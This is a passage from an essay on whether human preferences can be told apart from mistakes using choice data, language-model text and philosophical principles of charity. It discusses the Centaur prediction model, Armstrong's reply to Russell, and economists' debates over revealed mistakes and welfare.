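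Experience, like reflection, might correct people's mistakes. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people make mistakes because of cognitive limits, but stop making them once they have experienced the options. Under that assumption, observable choices can identify the preferences that matter for welfare. The assumption seems right for someone who avoids an unfamiliar fruit until they try it and then orders it every day, but wrong for habits and addictions, which get stronger with experience.

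### What a good predictor learns

Perhaps a machine could learn the difference between preferences and mistakes from enough data about people. Centaur is an ambitious attempt to predict human choices from data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by training a language model on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a written description of the experiment and the person's choices so far.

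In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original language model. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.) It also predicted choices in new settings, including in a familiar experiment with a new story about magic carpets and in a test of logical reasoning, a subject absent from its training data.

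Centaur predicts people's mistakes as well as the rest of their behaviour. In one experiment, people make two choices in a row to find treasure. Some plan ahead using what they know about where the first choice leads, while others repeat whatever worked last time. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play by itself, it used both strategies and mixtures of the two, much as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes that Centaur replicates the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour.

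But researchers judged repeating lucky choices to be suboptimal because they assumed that people in the experiment want as much treasure as possible. Someone who doesn't plan ahead may be planning badly, or may not think a little more treasure is worth the effort. Centaur makes the same predictions in either case. It contains no separate reward function and doesn't mark any choice as a mistake, so it approximates the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows perfectly. Christiano's point about prediction still applies with far more data.

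In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition. A similar program could learn to predict creatures whose memories became clearer with time, or who remembered long lists better than short ones, though no serious theory of human memory allows either. Binz and colleagues do have evidence that Centaur learned something specifically human. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. However, this shows what Centaur learned from human data, and Orr and colleagues are concerned with what the same kind of program could have learned from other data. Their concern matters more for inferring preferences, because we can't use a program to determine whether people pursue their own wishes or defeat them if it would fit both kinds of people equally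 readily.

Centaur can still help researchers build models that people can read. Binz and colleagues used it to study how people choose between two products rated by several experts. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not, and revised the rule to account for them. The revised rule, in which people weigh the number of good ratings against the opinion of the most reliable expert, fits the data about as well as Centaur does. It is an explicit planner that we can debate, but we still have to decide whether trusting the best expert so much is a mistake.

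A program that makes the same choices as people may make them in a different way. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three AI systems. On 13 of the tasks, the systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier that used only the scores on those 13 tasks was barely better than chance at telling people from machines (0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One that used details such as whether a player repeated a winning choice reached 0.88. On three tasks that Centaur could also do, it behaved more like people than the other systems did, but a classifier still recognised 56% of its attempts as not human.

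This is a reason not to look for human preferences inside Centaur. But the details that Rmus and colleagues call "process" are themselves patterns in behaviour, so a program could match all of them and still work quite differently from a brain.

### Borrowing assumptions from text

Unlike a record of choices, books and conversations contain many remarks about what people wanted and how they went wrong. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that language models have learned our assumptions from such text.

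Armstrong was replying to Stuart Russell, who had questioned the practical importance of the impossibility result. Russell said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose the game he won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees, but says he has tried to lose to his young daughter and sometimes failed. To interpret a weak move, we have to know the context and what people usually want in it.

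Armstrong gave GPT-3, an early language model, two stories in which Kasparov makes the same weak queen move. In one, he plays Deep Blue for $700,000, and GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. In the other, he plays his daughter, and GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Both answers are sensible, but the test was easy because the story about the daughter stated that he was trying to encourage her to play.

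A reader who repeated the test got sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but mostly unhelpful ones from the original version. The original may have absorbed the same assumptions without learning to answer questions. Or the people who gave the feedback may have supplied some of the assumptions, in which case it matters who they were. Armstrong's own caveats are that a machine told to "ensure human flourishing" has to connect those words to the right things in the world and extend them sensibly to situations nobody has written about.

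Text supplies the assumptions that behaviour lacks. It should be enough to rule out the explanation that Kasparov wanted to lose to Deep Blue, because nearly everyone would reject it. Text is less reliable where people disagree or share a mistaken view, such as the exaggerated belief in human rationality that Liu and colleagues found in both people and language models.

### Is there a true reward to find?

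Philosophers of language have long worked on a similar problem. Suppose we are learning a foreign language, and a speaker looks at some fruit and uses a word that we thought meant "cake". The speaker may believe that the fruit is cake, or the word may mean "fruit". We have to infer both the speaker's belief and the word's meaning from one remark.

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson proposed to solve this with a *principle of charity*. We assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards, and then work out what the words mean. Davidson did not regard this as a guess that might turn out to be false. If a creature's beliefs seemed mostly absurd on every interpretation, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs at all. If the same goes for wants, we don't need evidence to rule out someone who systematically defeats all their own wishes, because describing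 anyone that way would misuse the word "want".

David Lewis's version of charity also covers the content of desires. It says we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires that would make sense of their behaviour and that someone with their life history could reasonably have. Lewis later pointed out that without some such limit, perverse combinations of beliefs and desires can fit any behaviour, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann proved decades later. His principle can exclude R_π, which an assumption of competence cannot, because nobody could reasonably have the desires that R_π implies. Applied to a whole life, it describes someone who wanted every burnt dinner and every missed train for its own sake.

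Interpreters risk reading their own values into other people. Someone who thinks that sensible people prefer fruit will conclude that our dessert eater prefers fruit. Lewis would reply that we have to consider what is reasonable given the *other* person's history, not ours. This helps if they grew up with different food, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether they want fruit or cake, since both are reasonable things to want. So charity settles broadly what someone wants but leaves many details open.

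In Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliably correct, Dennett thinks the thing really does have those beliefs and desires, which are patterns in its behaviour that we would miss if we looked only at its physical parts. For example, if we know that a hockey team wants to score, we can predict that its players will skate in the opposite direction after the teams change ends.

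Armstrong also describes the division into planner and reward as an intentional stance, but he adopts it in order to satisfy people's preferences. For that purpose, Dennett's test is less useful, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. We can reply on Dennett's behalf that real observers don't know the whole policy, so they can't use the indifferent planner to predict what a person will do. They would have to know that already to write the planner down. But assuming that a team wants to concede goals and always fails predicts its play just as easily as assuming that it wants to score. To exclude that interpretation, we have to rely on the stance's own assumption of rationality.

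Armstrong goes further than Dennett and says the decomposition "is not a natural fact about the world". He considers most interpretations of a person stupid, but doesn't think observation alone can identify the good ones, even with a perfect simulation of the person's brain. A reader objected that they know their own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in their brain. Armstrong replied that we would still have to point to the part of the simulation that contains it, and the reader accepted that the objection only moves the problem.

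I don't think this shows that there is no fact to find. We also need help to read an unknown script, but the texts still mean something. Someone's regret after eating cake is a real event in their brain, whether or not we can recognise it. Armstrong's view is more convincing where a person's reactions conflict, as when they enjoy the cake, regret it an hour later and remember it fondly the next day. We could know about all three reactions and still have to decide which one counts as their preference.

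### Mistakes and the rational agent inside

Economists have debated the same question because they need to know when a policy that overrides people's choices makes them better off. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that behaviour can reveal both mistakes and preferences if we add some assumptions.

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in a row. A woman will now pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if the next toss is tails, but only 40 cents for one that wins on heads. If she cares about the coin only because of the money, she must think that tails has a 60% chance. Next, we offer her either a ticket that wins fruit on tails or one that wins cake on heads, and she takes the fruit ticket. An observer who assumed that her beliefs were correct would infer that she prefers fruit. But given what she believes, we can infer only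 that

0.6 × V(fruit) ≥ 0.4 × V(cake),

where winning nothing is worth 0. Cake could be worth up to one and a half times as much as fruit. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, she chose the wrong ticket by her own standards.

We could instead explain her choices by saying that she likes tickets that win on tails. We reject this because people hardly ever care how a coin lands. That is a very safe assumption, but it is still an assumption about what she wants. The method works less well for our dessert eater, who knows exactly what cake and fruit are like and has no false belief to correct.

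In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without relying on true preferences. Option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. Our dessert eater chooses fruit when rested and cake when tired, so neither ranks above the other. Both rank above plain bread if the eater never takes bread when either dessert is available. A host who follows this rule won't serve bread, but can't use the rule to decide which dessert to serve on tired days.

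Bernheim and Rangel allow us to ignore some choices, for instance when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Ignoring all choices people make when tired would give the host an answer, but it would assume what is in dispute. The criterion also never overrules a mistake that someone always makes, such as choosing cake every time. Its defenders can reply that we should have very good evidence before overruling someone who always makes the same choice. Bernheim's later *The good, the bad, and the ugly* still describes many puzzles about why choices are inconsistent and lists several rival approaches to judging welfare when they are.

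Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the search for true preferences itself. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* describes how, faced with evidence that choices depend on context, many economists treated inconsistent choices as errors. In a 2016 article, Infante and his co-authors argue that this amounts to imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would be consistent if human psychology didn't interfere. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. Their example is someone with unlimited attention, reasoning ability and self-control in a cafeteria where the display affects which dessert looks tempting. This person could reason perfectly and still feel like having cake when it is at the front and fruit when it isn't, because reasoning doesn't determine what one feels like eating.

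Köszegi and Rabin could best reply that they don't need an agent of this kind. The woman with the tickets is wrong about the odds of a coin, and we can correct that without supposing that her preferences are complete and consistent. The argument from Infante and his co-authors is stronger when someone knows all the relevant facts and still wants different things in different settings. Calling one of those wants a mistake requires a standard that neither the person's beliefs nor their choices provide.

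Sugden proposes instead that we value people's opportunity to choose for themselves, whether or not they choose consistently. A host could then put out both desserts and let the guest decide. This avoids inferring a preference, but someone still has to decide which dessert goes at the front. It also doesn't help a machine that has to order the food before the guest arrives.
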